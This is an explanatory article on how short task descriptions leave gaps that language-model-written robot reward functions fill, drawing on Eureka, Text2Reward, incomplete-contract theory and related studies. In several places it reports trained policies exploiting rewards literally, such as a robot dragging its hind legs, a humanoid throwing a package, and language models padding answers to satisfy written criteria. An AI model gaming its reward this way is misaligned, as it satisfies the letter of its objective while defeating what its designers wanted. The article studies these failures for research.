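# How the gaps in a short task description carry over into rewards written by language models

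## Background: from a sentence to a reward function

Reward design with language models is a technique for training robots, mostly in simulation. A person describes a task in ordinary language, often in one sentence, and a large language model (a system such as GPT-4, trained on large amounts of text and code) writes the code that scores the robot's behaviour during training. Engineers traditionally write this code by hand.

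The task description is the text that the person writes, and the generated reward is the code that the model writes from it. The designer's intent is everything the person wants from the finished behaviour, whether or not they wrote it down. The description usually covers only a small part of that intent, and training cannot start from the description alone, so something else has to supply the rest.

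### Policies, simulators and rewards

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) describe the standard set-up in *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning*. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, which for a robot might be the angles of its joints and the speed of its torso. It then takes an action, such as applying a force at each joint, and receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to make the total reward over time as large as possible. This total is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that usually makes later rewards count for less.

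A robot with an untrained policy falls over often, so most of this learning happens in a simulator, a program that computes how the robot and the objects around it would move. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) trained the robots in *Eureka* in Isaac Gym, a simulator that runs on graphics processors and, by their account, speeds up policy learning by up to three orders of magnitude. A simulator also holds exact values for quantities a real robot could only estimate, so a reward function can look up the height of the torso or the distance from a fingertip to a pen.

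The reward function takes the current state and action and returns one number, which a sentence does not supply. *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of getting a four-legged robot to raise its body. The request becomes a penalty of the form w × |h − ψ|, where h is the current body height, ψ the desired height and w a weight. Somebody has to choose both ψ, in metres, and w. The value of w matters only relative to the other weights, because the full reward adds up several such terms and the weights set how much of one the robot should give up for another. A person can ask for speed and steadiness without deciding how much steadiness to give up for a little more speed, but the reward function sets that trade-off whether or not anyone thought about it.

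Rewards also contain more than the goal because the goal alone can provide too little signal to learn from. The simplest reward for opening a door is 1 when the door is open and 0 otherwise. An arm that moves at random will hardly ever open the door, so it will hardly ever receive a reward above 0. Designers therefore add intermediate terms, such as rewards for approaching or gripping the handle. This practice, known as reward shaping, is laborious. Ma and colleagues cite a survey of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners in which 92% reported designing rewards by manual trial and error and 89% said their rewards were sub-optimal.

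Three systems from 2023 used GPT-4 to turn a sentence into a reward function. In Yu and colleagues' system, the model first fills in a template describing the motion, then sets the parameters and weights of ready-made reward terms. A planner computes the movement in real time, so no policy is trained. In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had the model write free-form reward code. They gave it the sentence, a compact Python-style description of the environment, a set of helper functions and, in some runs, an example reward from another task. They trained a policy on the result, showed the user a video of it and passed the user's comments back to the model, on the grounds that people "seldom specify precise intent in a single interaction". Eureka followed a month later and automated the feedback.

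### The Eureka loop

Eureka searches for a reward by writing many, training on each and revising the best. Ma and colleagues set out the procedure as follows.

1. The system assembles a prompt from the task description, part of the simulator's source code and some general advice on writing rewards.
2. GPT-4 answers the same prompt 16 times, which yields 16 different reward functions. Some of them crash. In every environment tested, at least one of the first 16 ran.
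3. The simulator trains a separate policy on each reward that runs, always with the same learning algorithm and settings.
4. A success score, which is separate from all the candidate rewards, rates each trained policy. The reward behind the best-rated policy wins the round.
5. The system writes up the winner's training record as text: the value of every component of the reward at regular points in training, together with the success score and the length of the attempts. Ma and colleagues call this summary reward reflection.
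6. The winning reward and its summary go back to GPT-4 with a request for an improved version, and the next round begins.

One search run lasts five rounds, and each task gets five independent search runs, for up to 400 candidate rewards per task. From the earlier rounds, the prompt to GPT-4 includes only the latest winning reward and its summary. Each candidate gets one training run during the search. Ma and colleagues acknowledge in the first version of the paper that this makes the comparison noisier. The final reward gets five training runs.

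In one of their published examples of the revision step, the task description is "To make the humanoid run as fast as possible". In the second round, GPT-4 wrote a reward with two components: the exponential of forward speed and the exponential of torso height, which was meant to keep the robot upright. In the training record, the speed component rose from about 1 to 204 while the height component stayed near 3.3. GPT-4 replied that the height component had little effect on learning. It rescaled both components and added a third, a penalty on the energy of the robot's actions.

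The rescaling changes the robot's task by changing how much speed counts relative to height. Each component divides its quantity by a constant, called a temperature, before taking the exponential. Both temperatures were 1 at first, and the revision set them to 5 for speed and 10 for height. For a humanoid running at 5 metres per second with its torso 1.2 metres off the ground, an extra centimetre per second of speed added about 45 times as much reward as an extra centimetre of height under the first version, and about 5 times as much under the second. Nothing in the task description favours either ratio, and it doesn't mention posture or energy.

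The example also shows that the summary leaves out why a component stays flat. Training may be unable to improve it, or the robot may already do what it rewards, and both cases produce much the same row of numbers. Eureka's prompt tells the model to assume that training cannot optimise a flat component, and to rescale, rewrite or drop it.

### The success score

Generated rewards cannot be used to compare the policies trained on them, because each reward has a different scale. The loop therefore needs a fixed measure, the success score, which Ma and colleagues call the fitness function. The people who built the benchmark tasks had already supplied one for each task, and the paper prints it beside the task description.

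| Task description | Success score |
|---|---|
| To make the humanoid run as fast as possible | Distance gained since the previous step, in effect forward speed |
| To open the cabinet door | 1 if the cabinet's position variable exceeds 0.39, otherwise 0 |
| To make the quadcopter reach and hover near a fixed position | Minus the current distance to that position |
| To keep the ball on the table top without falling | How long the attempt lasts |
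| Pour water from a kettle held in one hand into a bucket held in the other (shortened) | 1 if the spout is within 0.05 of the bucket, otherwise 0 |

GPT-4 receives the values of the success score but never its code, and those values determine which of GPT-4's rewards are kept. The score is thus a second statement of the goal, written by a person in numbers. It can be much narrower than the task description. In the kettle task, it measures where the spout is but ignores the water. Ma and colleagues remark that the score may not fully match what people want, and that many open-ended tasks have no such score.

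### What informs the reward besides the sentence

In Eureka, the task description is one of many inputs used to generate the reward, and often the shortest, so the reward is not simply a translation of the description.

- The simulator's code. An automatic script cuts out the part that computes the robot's observations and leaves out any existing reward. Ma and colleagues give the reason plainly in the first version of the paper: this code tends to reveal what the environment is about and which variables a reward should use. The humanoid's description, for instance, gives no direction to run in, but its code has variables named `targets` and `angle_to_target`.
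- The limits of that code. The prompt forbids any input variable that the environment does not already define. If the simulator has no variable for noise, a generated reward has no direct way to penalise a noisy gait, however much the designer would like a quiet one.
- General instructions and tips. The prompt casts the model as a reward engineer, shows a sample function header with an object position and a goal position in it, and suggests devices such as the exponentials in the humanoid example. These tips are the same for every task. None of them concerns safety or realism; DrEureka, a follow-up from 2024, added a safety clause.
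- The success score, both through the values reported to the model and through the choice of which reward survives each round. In two tasks where a hand turns an object, it enters more directly still: the experimenters added the benchmark's bonus for reaching the target to the generated reward.
- The training statistics, the previous winner's code and a short guide to interpreting the numbers.
- The learning algorithm's settings. The benchmark's authors had tuned them to suit the human-written rewards, and they affect which candidates train well.
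- The model's own training data. *Discovering Temporal Structure*, an overview of a neighbouring branch of reinforcement learning, points out that reward code for simulated robots is already on the internet, so a model may be varying examples it has met before.
- Human help, in some experiments: a hand-written reward to start from, or a person's comments in place of the automatic statistics.

It is hard to say how much the training data contributed. Ma and colleagues argue that GPT-4's training data can have included little about their benchmarks, which came out around or after the model's knowledge cut-off of September 2021. They also grant that researchers had long used many of the simpler tasks in other forms, and making a simulated humanoid run is a well-known problem. The argument is weaker for newer models because Eureka's prompts and example rewards have been public since 2023.

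The way a prompt presents the environment's variables can affect whether a model writes working reward code. *Text2Touch* (2025) applied Eureka's original prompt to a robot hand with a sense of touch. The environment had over 70 variables, compared with around ten in Eureka's examples, and the models tested often produced syntax errors or confused variable types. Code failures fell sharply once the prompt listed every available variable by name and type, even though the list did not make the task itself any clearer.

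Sometimes the other inputs may even have to override the task description. One of the two-handed benchmark tasks is called DoorOpenInward. Its official description, which GPT-4 received word for word, is to close an open door. But the task is scored as a success when `door_handle_dist` is greater than 0.5, which looks like a test for an open door. If that reading is right, a reward that followed the description would score worse than one that ignored it.

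### The reward design problem

Ma and colleagues formally define the problem such systems are meant to solve, adapting earlier work by Singh, Lewis and Barto. Given a string l that specifies the task, the system should output reward code R that maximises F(A(R)). The learning algorithm A uses R to produce a policy, and F scores how well that policy succeeds. Because l does not appear in F(A(R)), it can help the model write a good reward but does not determine which reward is best.

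Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, put the instruction back in. They define the reward design problem by five parts, ⟨𝓘, 𝓔, 𝓡, 𝓛, 𝓢⟩:

- 𝓘 is the space of possible instructions. An instruction I is usually text, though the definition also allows video and other forms. A task description is one such I.
- 𝓔 is the space of environments. Each environment E consists of what the agent can observe, what it can do, and how the world changes when it does it.
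- 𝓡 is the space of reward functions, from which the system has to pick one.
- 𝓛 is the learning algorithm. It takes an environment and a reward function and returns a trained policy.
- 𝓢 is the score function. It takes a policy and an instruction, compares the behaviour with the instruction, and returns a number.

The aim is to find the reward function R that maximizes 𝓢(𝓛(E, R), I). The learning algorithm and the score function stay fixed, and only R varies.

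Unlike the score F in Eureka's version, 𝓢 takes the instruction as a second argument. For example, one instruction might be to push a box to a target, and another to push it there gently with both hands. If F only checks whether the box arrived, the same rewards are best for both, and the extra words can affect the outcome only through the language model's first guess and its revisions. With 𝓢, the best reward can change with the wording. The definition doesn't specify how to compute such a score, which is a hard problem of its own. Lee and colleagues use a vision-language model, which accepts images or video along with text, to judge recordings of the trained robot.

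Even this version compares behaviour only with what the designer wrote down. If the designer also cared about the floor but never mentioned it, a policy that scrapes the box across the floor could still earn a perfect score. The reward that produced this policy would then be a correct solution to the problem as defined.

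## What it means for a task description to be underspecified

A task description is underspecified when several rewards fit its words and the best policies for those rewards differ in ways the designer cares about. For example, "Push the box to the target" is underspecified if the designer also wants to avoid scratching the floor.

Let I be the task description, and let π(R) be the policy that earns the most under reward R. Let Fit(I) be the set of rewards R for which a reader who knew only the description would accept π(R) as doing the task. The description is underspecified for a given designer if Fit(I) contains two rewards, R₁ and R₂, such that the designer prefers π(R₁) to π(R₂).

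Under this definition, much of the variety among generated rewards is harmless. Doubling the reward everywhere leaves the best policy unchanged. Another edit might make a walking robot start with its left foot instead of its right, which few designers would mind. The definition also depends on who wrote the description. "Make the humanoid run as fast as possible" is complete for someone who wants a speed record in a simulator, but it leaves too much out for someone who has to pay for repairs to a real robot's knees.

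Whether a task description is underspecified doesn't depend on how the language model behaves. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga et al., 2025) defines task ambiguity in much the same way and separates it from the model's own uncertainty. A model might write the same reward 16 times for an underspecified description, or 16 different rewards for a clear one. Agreement among the samples is therefore no evidence that the designer specified enough.

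### Four sources

Descriptions fall short through ambiguity, vagueness, omission and unstated weights, and one sentence can suffer from all four.

An ambiguous description has two or more readings. In *Text2Reward* (2023), Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4 the instruction "control the Ant to lie down". The Ant is a simulated four-legged robot that can lie on its belly or on its back. The researchers reviewed 100 attempts at this task and counted 98% as successes. Yet in a demonstration of how user feedback works, they watched the trained robot lie down and then asked for it to lie the other way up. A version of the task in *RF-Agent* (2026), a later paper on generated rewards, specifies that the ant should lie "on its back (belly-up)" with its feet towards the sky. A description can also have several readings because it leaves out a referent. For example, the command "Stay away" in *Masked IRL*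 (2025) doesn't specify what the robot should stay away from.

Words such as "fast", "gently" and "safely" are vague because they set no threshold, though their meaning is clear enough. Even a plain verb can be vague in this way. "Open the cabinet door" doesn't specify how far, so the 0.39 in Eureka's success score can't be inferred from it. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) used the description "Walk forward with a trot gait", which gives no speed, but its tests commanded 0.5 metres per second.

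Context seems to help less with general words than with ambiguous ones. *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts* (2026) reports experiments in which language models learned invented words. When a word had several unrelated meanings, the surrounding text determined which one applied, but umbrella terms stayed general even in context. The experiments did not involve rewards, but "safely" is much more like an umbrella term than like a word with two meanings.

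Another task description from the *ROOT* experiments, "Move sideways with a crab-crawling gait", is too vague to determine which of two measures of success is right. Sadikoglu and colleagues scored the trained policies on both, and the rankings were opposite. On a measure based on when the feet touched the ground, the Text2Reward policy scored 65% and the policy from their own system, ROOT, scored 48%. When a model rated videos of the policies out of 5, Text2Reward got 2.72 and ROOT got 4.44. Noise may explain some of the disagreement, because the 65% varied a good deal between evaluation runs.

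Omission is harder to notice, because the description contains no word for a reader to question. Xie and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a robot to open a cabinet without saying whether to pull the handle or the edge of the door. Both open the cabinet, but pulling the edge is more likely to damage the furniture and the robot. An omission can even look like an improvement. In one of their door-opening tasks, an expert's reward had a final stage for steadying the door. A generated reward lacked that stage, and the robot learned faster with it. The omission helps if the designer only wants the door open and hurts if the designer minds the door swinging, but the learning curve looks better in both cases.

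Finally, a description can name every requirement without specifying how much of one to give up for another. The *RF-Agent* description that specifies the ant's posture also includes the instruction to lie down "as quickly and stably as possible". A quicker drop may be less stable, and the phrase doesn't specify how much stability to give up for speed.

### The cup example

Suppose the description is "bring the cup to the table quickly", and the robot can carry the cup in two ways. Carry A takes 4 seconds with a peak acceleration of 6 m/s², and carry B takes 7 seconds with a peak acceleration of 1.5 m/s². Let the reward be −t − wa, where t is the time, a is the peak acceleration and w is a weight.

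| Weight w | Reward | Carry A | Carry B | Better carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −t | −4 | −7 | A |
| 0.5 | −t − 0.5a | −7 | −7.75 | A |
| 1 | −t − a | −10 | −8.5 | B |

The two carries tie when 4 + 6w = 7 + 1.5w, which gives w = 2/3. The robot should rush if w is lower and take its time if w is higher. The weight w is the number of seconds the designer would wait to reduce the peak acceleration by one unit. Someone with an empty plastic cup might set it near zero, and someone with a full cup of hot coffee might set it well above 1, though both could have written the same task description.

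Leaving acceleration out of the reward still sets a weight for it, since the reward −t is the case w = 0. An omission is in this sense an unstated weight that somebody has set to zero, usually without noticing. The word "quickly" rules out very little, since it suggests only that time should count for something, and a 7-second carry may well be quick for a full cup.

Experiments with generated rewards show the same freedom. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models as Efficient Reward Function Searchers for Custom-Environment Multi-Objective Reinforcement*, asked GPT-4o to weight the reward components for a task where simulated mobile agents collect data. The agents had to avoid collisions, serve their targets on time and save energy. GPT-4o proposed five sets of weights from one description, and three failed to meet the requirements. Of the two that met them, one did better on timely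 service and the other on energy use. When the researchers removed the request to balance the components, the ratios between weights shifted by a factor of up to 50.

Asking for balanced weights is also a way of choosing weights. The prompt in *MLREF* (2026), another system for generating rewards, includes instructions to keep the weights at "balanced magnitudes" so that no component dominates, and to consider the relative importance of each component. For the hot coffee, though, a designer might want one component to dominate.

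*Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) studies generated rewards used to allocate a scarce resource, such as help from a health worker. Its one-line prompts have the form "Prioritize low-income beneficiaries and older beneficiaries". Such a prompt is ambiguous, because one reward that fits it counts only people in both groups, while another counts people in either group and counts those in both twice. The prompt also leaves the weight of each group unstated. An earlier system that left the choice of reward to the language model sometimes strongly favoured one group, and at other times picked a reward even though another candidate served both groups better. A prompt about low income alone omitted education, and it reduced the benefits going to highly educated people.

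### Faults that can pass for underspecification

A robot can fail to do what its designer intended even when the task description was clear. Sadikoglu and colleagues define the behavioral gap as the average discrepancy between what the trained robot does and what the user intended. They write it as Δ = E[d(τ, T)], where τ is a recorded attempt, T is the task, and d is a judgement that only the user can make. The gap does not identify the cause of the discrepancy, which may be an underspecified description, a reward that contradicts the description, an error in the code, or training that never finds the reward's best policy.

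Contradiction is the easiest of these to confuse with underspecification. Sadikoglu and colleagues give the example of a four-legged robot that is told to trot but pulls itself along with its front legs, dragging the hind ones, and still collects a high reward for moving forward. In a trot, diagonally opposite legs move together, so a reward that ignores leg coordination does not fit the word, and the fault lies in the reward. Lee and colleagues report a similar failure, in which a humanoid trained on a reward from Eureka threw a package that it was supposed to push to a target. A throw is not a push, so the reward was wrong. Their humanoids sometimes kicked the package instead, which is harder to classify because some readers would accept a kick as a kind of push, and the definition is only as precise as the ordinary words in the description.

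Some coding errors are easier to notice than others. Xie and colleagues found errors, such as references to variables that did not exist, in 13 of 100 reward functions that GPT-4 wrote without an example and 10 of 100 that it wrote with one. Most such errors stop the program, and running the code and returning the error messages to the model brought the rate close to zero. A wrong sign is harder to notice because the code still runs. Xie, Xu and colleagues deliberately turned a penalty for collisions into a bonus and asked GPT-4o to repair the reward. With a prompt modelled on Eureka's, it changed only the weights, even after the researchers told it that the code contained errors. A separate step that checked each component against its requirement found the mistake. Someone who saw only the revised weights might have concluded that the description was unclear about priorities.

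The remaining possibility is that training failed. In one *Text2Reward* task, the instruction explicitly requires cube A to end up on cube B, still and no longer in the gripper. The first generated reward reflected this. It gave 5 points per step for a finished stack and at most 3 for holding the cube in place, so the best policy was to let go. The trained robot stacked the cube but kept holding it, which earned nearly 3 points per step. It had apparently not learned that letting go would earn 5. After the user pointed this out, GPT-4 rewrote the reward to give separate points for letting go.

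Xie and colleagues also list "clean up the desk" as an under-specified instruction. They contrast it with an instruction to pick up the items and put them in the drawer, which they say has the same intent but is easier to learn. If the intent is the same, the main problem with the short version is that it makes training harder. But a robot could also clear a desk by sweeping everything onto the floor, and if the designer would object to that, the short version omits a requirement.

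Training can also fail to improve a quality that the reward explicitly favours. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes language models trained to produce process models, which are formal descriptions of workflows. In one experiment, the reward gave extra weight to semantic quality, but for one of the two language models tested, semantic quality fell slightly, by 0.019, while another kind of quality rose. A more precise task description would not have helped, because the reward already included that priority.

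### Incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that designers cannot close the gap by writing longer, more careful descriptions. They compare a reward function to an employment contract. Ideally, this would be a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that fixes the agent's pay for every action in every state of the world. Economists and lawyers have long accepted that such contracts are routinely impossible. Even "deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200" does not specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

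Several of the reasons carry over to rewards. The last column below adds an example of each from generated rewards.

| Why contracts are incomplete | Counterpart in reward design | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can think of every contingency | The designer overlooks a side effect | Scratches on the floor under the box |
| Drafting takes effort | Engineering takes effort | One sentence in place of a page |
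| A court could not observe or verify the event | No workable reward can capture the requirement | A quiet gait, in a simulator with no variable for noise |
| The parties plan to renegotiate | The designer plans to revise the reward | A user's comments on a video of the robot |

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that reward misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". By misspecification they mean any divergence between the reward and what people value, so the term covers omissions as well as contradictions. They argue from analogy and reasoning, without experiments. Their argument is strongest for a robot that will work in people's homes, where no one could list everything that might go wrong, and weaker for a benchmark task in a closed simulator, where the designer may care only about the score.

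People nonetheless hire each other on incomplete contracts every day. To explain how, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow an example from earlier work on AI safety. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, and someone later puts a vase in its path. The robot's reward covers only boxes, so it knocks the vase over. A person paid by the box walks around the vase, even though her contract doesn't mention vases either. She knows she could lose money, her job or her reputation if she broke it, and she would probably feel bad about it. Her contract also contains implied terms, which courts and customs supply, and both parties know this when they sign.

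Whether the implied term forbids breaking the vase depends on the situation. If the boxes hold urgently needed medical equipment, nobody cares about the vase, though the patients may care very much if it is sacred to them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want machines that can predict what a community would condemn in a new situation, rather than machines loaded with the community's norms, which they consider as impossible as writing a complete contract. They conjecture that any robust solution to the alignment problem will need such outside help.

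### Where the analogy breaks down

Outside penalties influence the contractor because she has interests of her own, but a policy in training is shaped only by its reward. Suppose the robot earns 1 point per box and the straight path, through the vase, saves a tenth of a second per trip. Over a long enough shift, the robot saves enough time to move an extra box, so the best policy breaks the vase. Fines, gossip and guilt make no difference unless someone adds them to the reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concede that outside penalties "seem difficult to transpose" to AI. They suggest copying guilt instead, by giving the machine a loss whenever it predicts that people would judge an action wrongful. That loss would also be part of the reward, and someone would have to choose its size.

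Shared norms help least with choosing how much weight a term should get. Most people would agree that a robot shouldn't spill hot coffee on a guest, and from that norm one can infer that the reward in the cup example needs a term for acceleration. But no norm determines whether the term's weight should be 0.6 or 0.7, even though which way of carrying the cup is better changes between those two values.

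The same difference limits a piece of advice from contract economics. When an employer can measure only part of a job, it may be wise to weaken the incentive on that part. A teacher on a fixed salary has less reason to drill pupils for tests at the expense of creative problem-solving. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a self-driving car might likewise need a weaker reward for speed, so that a less reliable reward for considerate driving can take full effect. This works if the reward contains a term for considerate driving. Without such a term, weakening the reward for speed doesn't change which behavior scores higher. Under −0.5t, carry A still beats carry B, by −2 to −3.5. Unlike a teacher, who has her own reasons to teach well without a bonus, the policy has only the reward to shape its behavior.

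A policy can still optimise a criterion literally when the criterion is kept in words. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), which covers systems that use written criteria directly as the standard for training, describes policies that satisfy the wording of a criterion but violate its meaning, for instance by padding answers to appear complete. It attributes this to ambiguity and underspecification in the criteria. Literal optimisation is a design choice, however. In inverse reward design, the robot treats its written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted.

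Hadfield also co-wrote a later paper that extends the argument to chatbots, *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stańczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025). The paper points out that a requirement such as "no harmful bias" is underspecified because both "harmful" and "bias" depend on context. It looks to social norms, economics and law to fill such gaps, and deliberately leaves the technical details to others. The proposal was still a research programme seven years after the original paper.

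When a language model writes the reward, its role is the closest to the contractor's. It reads the designer's sentence and can add what the designer left unsaid, as listeners do in conversation. It could well include a penalty for broken objects in a reward for moving boxes. But the contractor interprets her contract when the vase appears, and can look at the vase, the boxes and the people waiting for them. The language model has to interpret the description before training, using variables that the simulator already has, and the policy trained on the reward never sees the description. Even a penalty for breaking vases won't change the path the robot learns if the training room contains no vases, because the penalty will be zero on every attempt.

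## What language models fill in by default

A language model that writes a reward has to give each requirement a measurable meaning, even when the prompt doesn't make clear what the words mean. The meaning it uses then is its default interpretation, which can be surprising even for a plain word like "open".

Zeng, Mu and Shao (2024), in *Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment*, gave GPT-4 two jobs. It first wrote a reward function with adjustable weights. During training it also ranked recorded attempts from best to worst, and a separate procedure adjusted the weights to bring the reward's ranking into line with GPT-4's. GPT-4 saw each attempt as a short list of numbers. When the task description was "open the cabinet drawer", it ranked three of the attempts like this:

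| GPT-4's rank | Drawer position (higher is more open) | Gripper's distance from drawer | Gripper's alignment (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.0088 | 0.0988 | 0.9998 |
| Middle | 0.0510 | 0.1748 | 0.9866 |
| Worst | 0.0651 | 0.6472 | 0.7687 |

GPT-4 compared three attempts at opening a drawer and ranked highest the one that had moved the drawer least. Zeng and colleagues explain that it treated opening as a yes-or-no goal. It counted all three drawers as open, so it ranked the attempts by the gripper's alignment and distance. The researchers argue that people assume pulling a drawer further is better, whereas the model interpreted the words more literally. Adding "as much as possible" to the task description helped to remove the ambiguity, and five of the nine task descriptions in their experiments contain that phrase.

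A yes-or-no reading of "open" can be reasonable. Eureka's success score for its cabinet task is also yes-or-no, but it has a threshold of 0.39, while GPT-4's version seems to count almost any movement as open. The longer description also changes the task by requiring the drawer to be pulled out to its stop, which someone who only wants a spoon doesn't need.

GPT-4 made this error while ranking attempts, not while writing the reward, but the error could still affect the reward because the weights depend on the ranking. Zeng and colleagues' printed ranking prompt includes a worked example in which the attempt that pulled the drawer further is ranked higher. They don't specify whether GPT-4 had that example when it made the error.

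Models also have to fill in numbers. Zeng and colleagues describe a case in which the model in Yu and colleagues' system set a four-legged robot's torso height to 0.3 metres for a moonwalk. When asked about this figure, the model answered that it was "arbitrary" and should depend on the robot.

### What the prompt contributes

A reward may lack a safety term because the prompt discouraged it. Zeng and colleagues told GPT-4 to use only features directly related to the task and to "minimize additional considerations such as regularization". In robot rewards, regularization usually means penalties for behaviour such as large or abrupt actions. A reward written under that instruction is therefore poor evidence of whether GPT-4 would have penalised jerky movement without it.

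Other parts of the same prompt encourage penalties. One line contains a question about what the robot should avoid and an instruction to turn the answer into penalty terms, and the list of available observations includes a true-or-false collision signal. The published rewards for opening a drawer and pushing a chair both penalise collisions, although neither task description mentions them. The published reward for opening a pair of scissors includes a small penalty on the scissors' speed, to ensure "smooth opening" according to the code comments. This penalty looks more like GPT-4's own addition, since it goes against the instruction about regularization.

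A term's name can also be misleading. The drawer reward has a component called `alignment_reward`, but it computes the gripper's distance from the handle, as does the next component, `approach_reward`. The function therefore counts closeness twice and never uses the gripper's orientation, even though it was available.

### Fairness and negotiating styles

Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Design with Language Models*, tested how a model interprets several hard-to-define terms. The model, a version of GPT-3 called text-davinci-002, read a description of what an agent had done and answered whether it met the user's objective, but did not write reward code. A yes became a reward of 1 and a no became 0, so the rewards directly reflected the model's interpretation of the term.

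One experiment used four well-known games in which two players each choose between two actions. The prompt listed the four possible outcomes and asked which ones satisfied a named concept, with no examples. In the game of Chicken, the players' rewards were (2, 2), (1, 3), (3, 1) or (0, 0), and the concepts pick out different outcomes:

| Concept | Definition | Outcomes that satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
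| Total welfare | The largest sum of rewards | (2, 2), (1, 3), (3, 1) |
| Equality | The same reward for both players | (2, 2), (0, 0) |
| Rawlsian fairness | The best result for whoever gets least | (2, 2) |
| Pareto-optimality | Neither player can gain unless the other loses | (2, 2), (1, 3), (3, 1) |

A request for a "fair" outcome would leave open whether (0, 0), where both players get nothing, is acceptable, because it is acceptable under equality but not under Rawlsian fairness.

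Naming the concept raised the model's average accuracy from 19% to 61%. An answer counted as a failure if it included any wrong outcome. The model defined three of the concepts correctly. It described Rawlsian fairness as the least a player could get against an opponent who maximises their own reward, which resembles a different idea from game theory. It also made mistakes when applying definitions it had got right. Accuracy fell for most concepts when Kwon and colleagues shuffled the rewards among the outcomes. They suspect this happened because the standard versions of the games were in the training data. Agents trained on the model's answers always reached a correct outcome for total welfare and equality, and did so 75% of the time for the other two concepts.

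In a second experiment, an agent had to accept or reject another player's proposed split of a sum of money. The user had a hidden rule, such as rejecting any offer below 30% of the total, and the prompt conveyed it only through examples. One example with a short explanation was enough for high accuracy. When Kwon and colleagues removed the explanation, accuracy dropped by 31.67% on average.

In the third experiment, an agent called Alice negotiated with a partner called Bob over books, hats and balls, and the model judged whether her style was versatile, competitive, stubborn or that of a push-over. The prompt gave three sample negotiations, each with a verdict and a short explanation. The model's judgements were right 90% of the time on average, compared with 50% for a small network trained on the same examples. Agents trained on the model's judgements showed the right style 80% of the time,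 close to the 84% for agents trained on the true reward.

"Right" here means matching the researchers' own definitions, which the model was not shown. They defined a versatile negotiator as one who never makes the same proposal twice, and a competitive one as one who ends up with more points than Bob. These definitions are narrow, since a hard bargainer who sometimes loses could also count as competitive. In a pilot, ten users picked or invented a style and supplied their own examples. They rated the resulting agents 3.72 out of 5 for fit, compared with 1.56 for agents trained towards the opposite style.

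The model seems to have relied more on the explanations than on the word itself. With "stubborn" in the prompt, accuracy was 97%. Replacing the word with "headstrong", "obstinate" or the rare "froward" lowered accuracy to 91% on average, while changing or removing the explanations lowered it to 79%. But every negotiation prompt included examples, so the experiment doesn't show how the model would have interpreted "stubborn" on its own.

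Much stronger models have since replaced text-davinci-002, but wording can still matter a great deal. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested vision-language models that score recordings of robots against an instruction. The scores had an average standard deviation of 0.09 when the researchers repeated the same request ten times, and 0.52 when they paraphrased the instruction for the same recording.

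### "Safely"

For walking robots, the safety requirements that can be measured mostly protect the robot itself. In *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion*, Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Qwen 3.6 propose formal safety, speed and gait requirements for a simulated four-legged robot. A typical requirement keeps the torso's tilt below some limit throughout a short window of time. The models chose which quantities to limit. The researchers estimated most of the limits from recordings of expert policies and discarded any requirement that the experts violated more than half the time. The reward depended on how far within each limit the robot stayed at its worst moment in the window.

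The table lists the safety-related quantities from that study, together with the collision signal from Zeng and colleagues' rewards.

| Observable | What a limit or penalty discourages | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Torque at each joint | Overloading the motors | A weaker push that still hurts someone |
| Tilt of the torso | Tipping over | Anything the robot hits while upright |
| Height of the centre of mass | Collapsing | Running into a wall at full height |
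| Number of feet on the ground | Losing support | What the feet land on |
| True-or-false collision signal | Touching the surroundings | The difference between a brush and a crash |

The torque limit in the published example is 18 newton metres, which is also the most the motors can deliver. A robot that stays within its hardware's abilities therefore always meets the requirement, and only the margin below the limit can affect the reward. That margin may have little effect, because Atasever and colleagues combine the requirements in each group with a soft minimum, a kind of average that gives the most weight to the smallest margin. If the margins enter in the units of the printed formulas, a tilt margin of 0.2 radians outweighs a torque margin of 5 newton metres because 0.2 is the smaller number, so the choice of units acts as an unstated weight.

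A safety term can also lose influence as a reward changes. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, GPT-4 reviewed five attempts at inserting a peg into a hole and proposed raising four weights that reward progress and lowering one. It left the collision penalty at 20 points because none of the attempts had included a collision. Each increase in the other weights makes that penalty smaller relative to the rest of the reward.

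In driving tasks, a language model can treat speed as part of safety. *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (2025) describes a system in which a language model scores a simulated car's behaviour from 0 to 10, and the score feeds into the reward. The model is prompted to prioritise avoiding collisions, "maintaining approximately 30 m/s if safe" and smooth, human-like driving. The prompt specifies the speed but leaves the model to decide when it is safe. The model receives only information about the car's lane, so it may be unable to account for a vehicle about to merge from another lane.

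Some systems have a model analyse the task before it writes any code. *LearningFlow* (2025), which generates rewards for urban driving, does this and then provides a list of the variables the reward can use. The reward may still not penalise a danger identified in the analysis if none of those variables records it.

### "Gently"

Speed, contact force and abruptness are all plausible measures of gentleness, but they can rank the same grips differently. Suppose one gripper closes on an egg at 2 centimetres per second and squeezes with 40 newtons, while another closes at 10 centimetres per second and stops at 3 newtons. A penalty on speed favours the first gripper, which breaks the egg, and a penalty on force favours the second. A penalty on changes in the robot's action does not penalise a steady squeeze, however hard it is.

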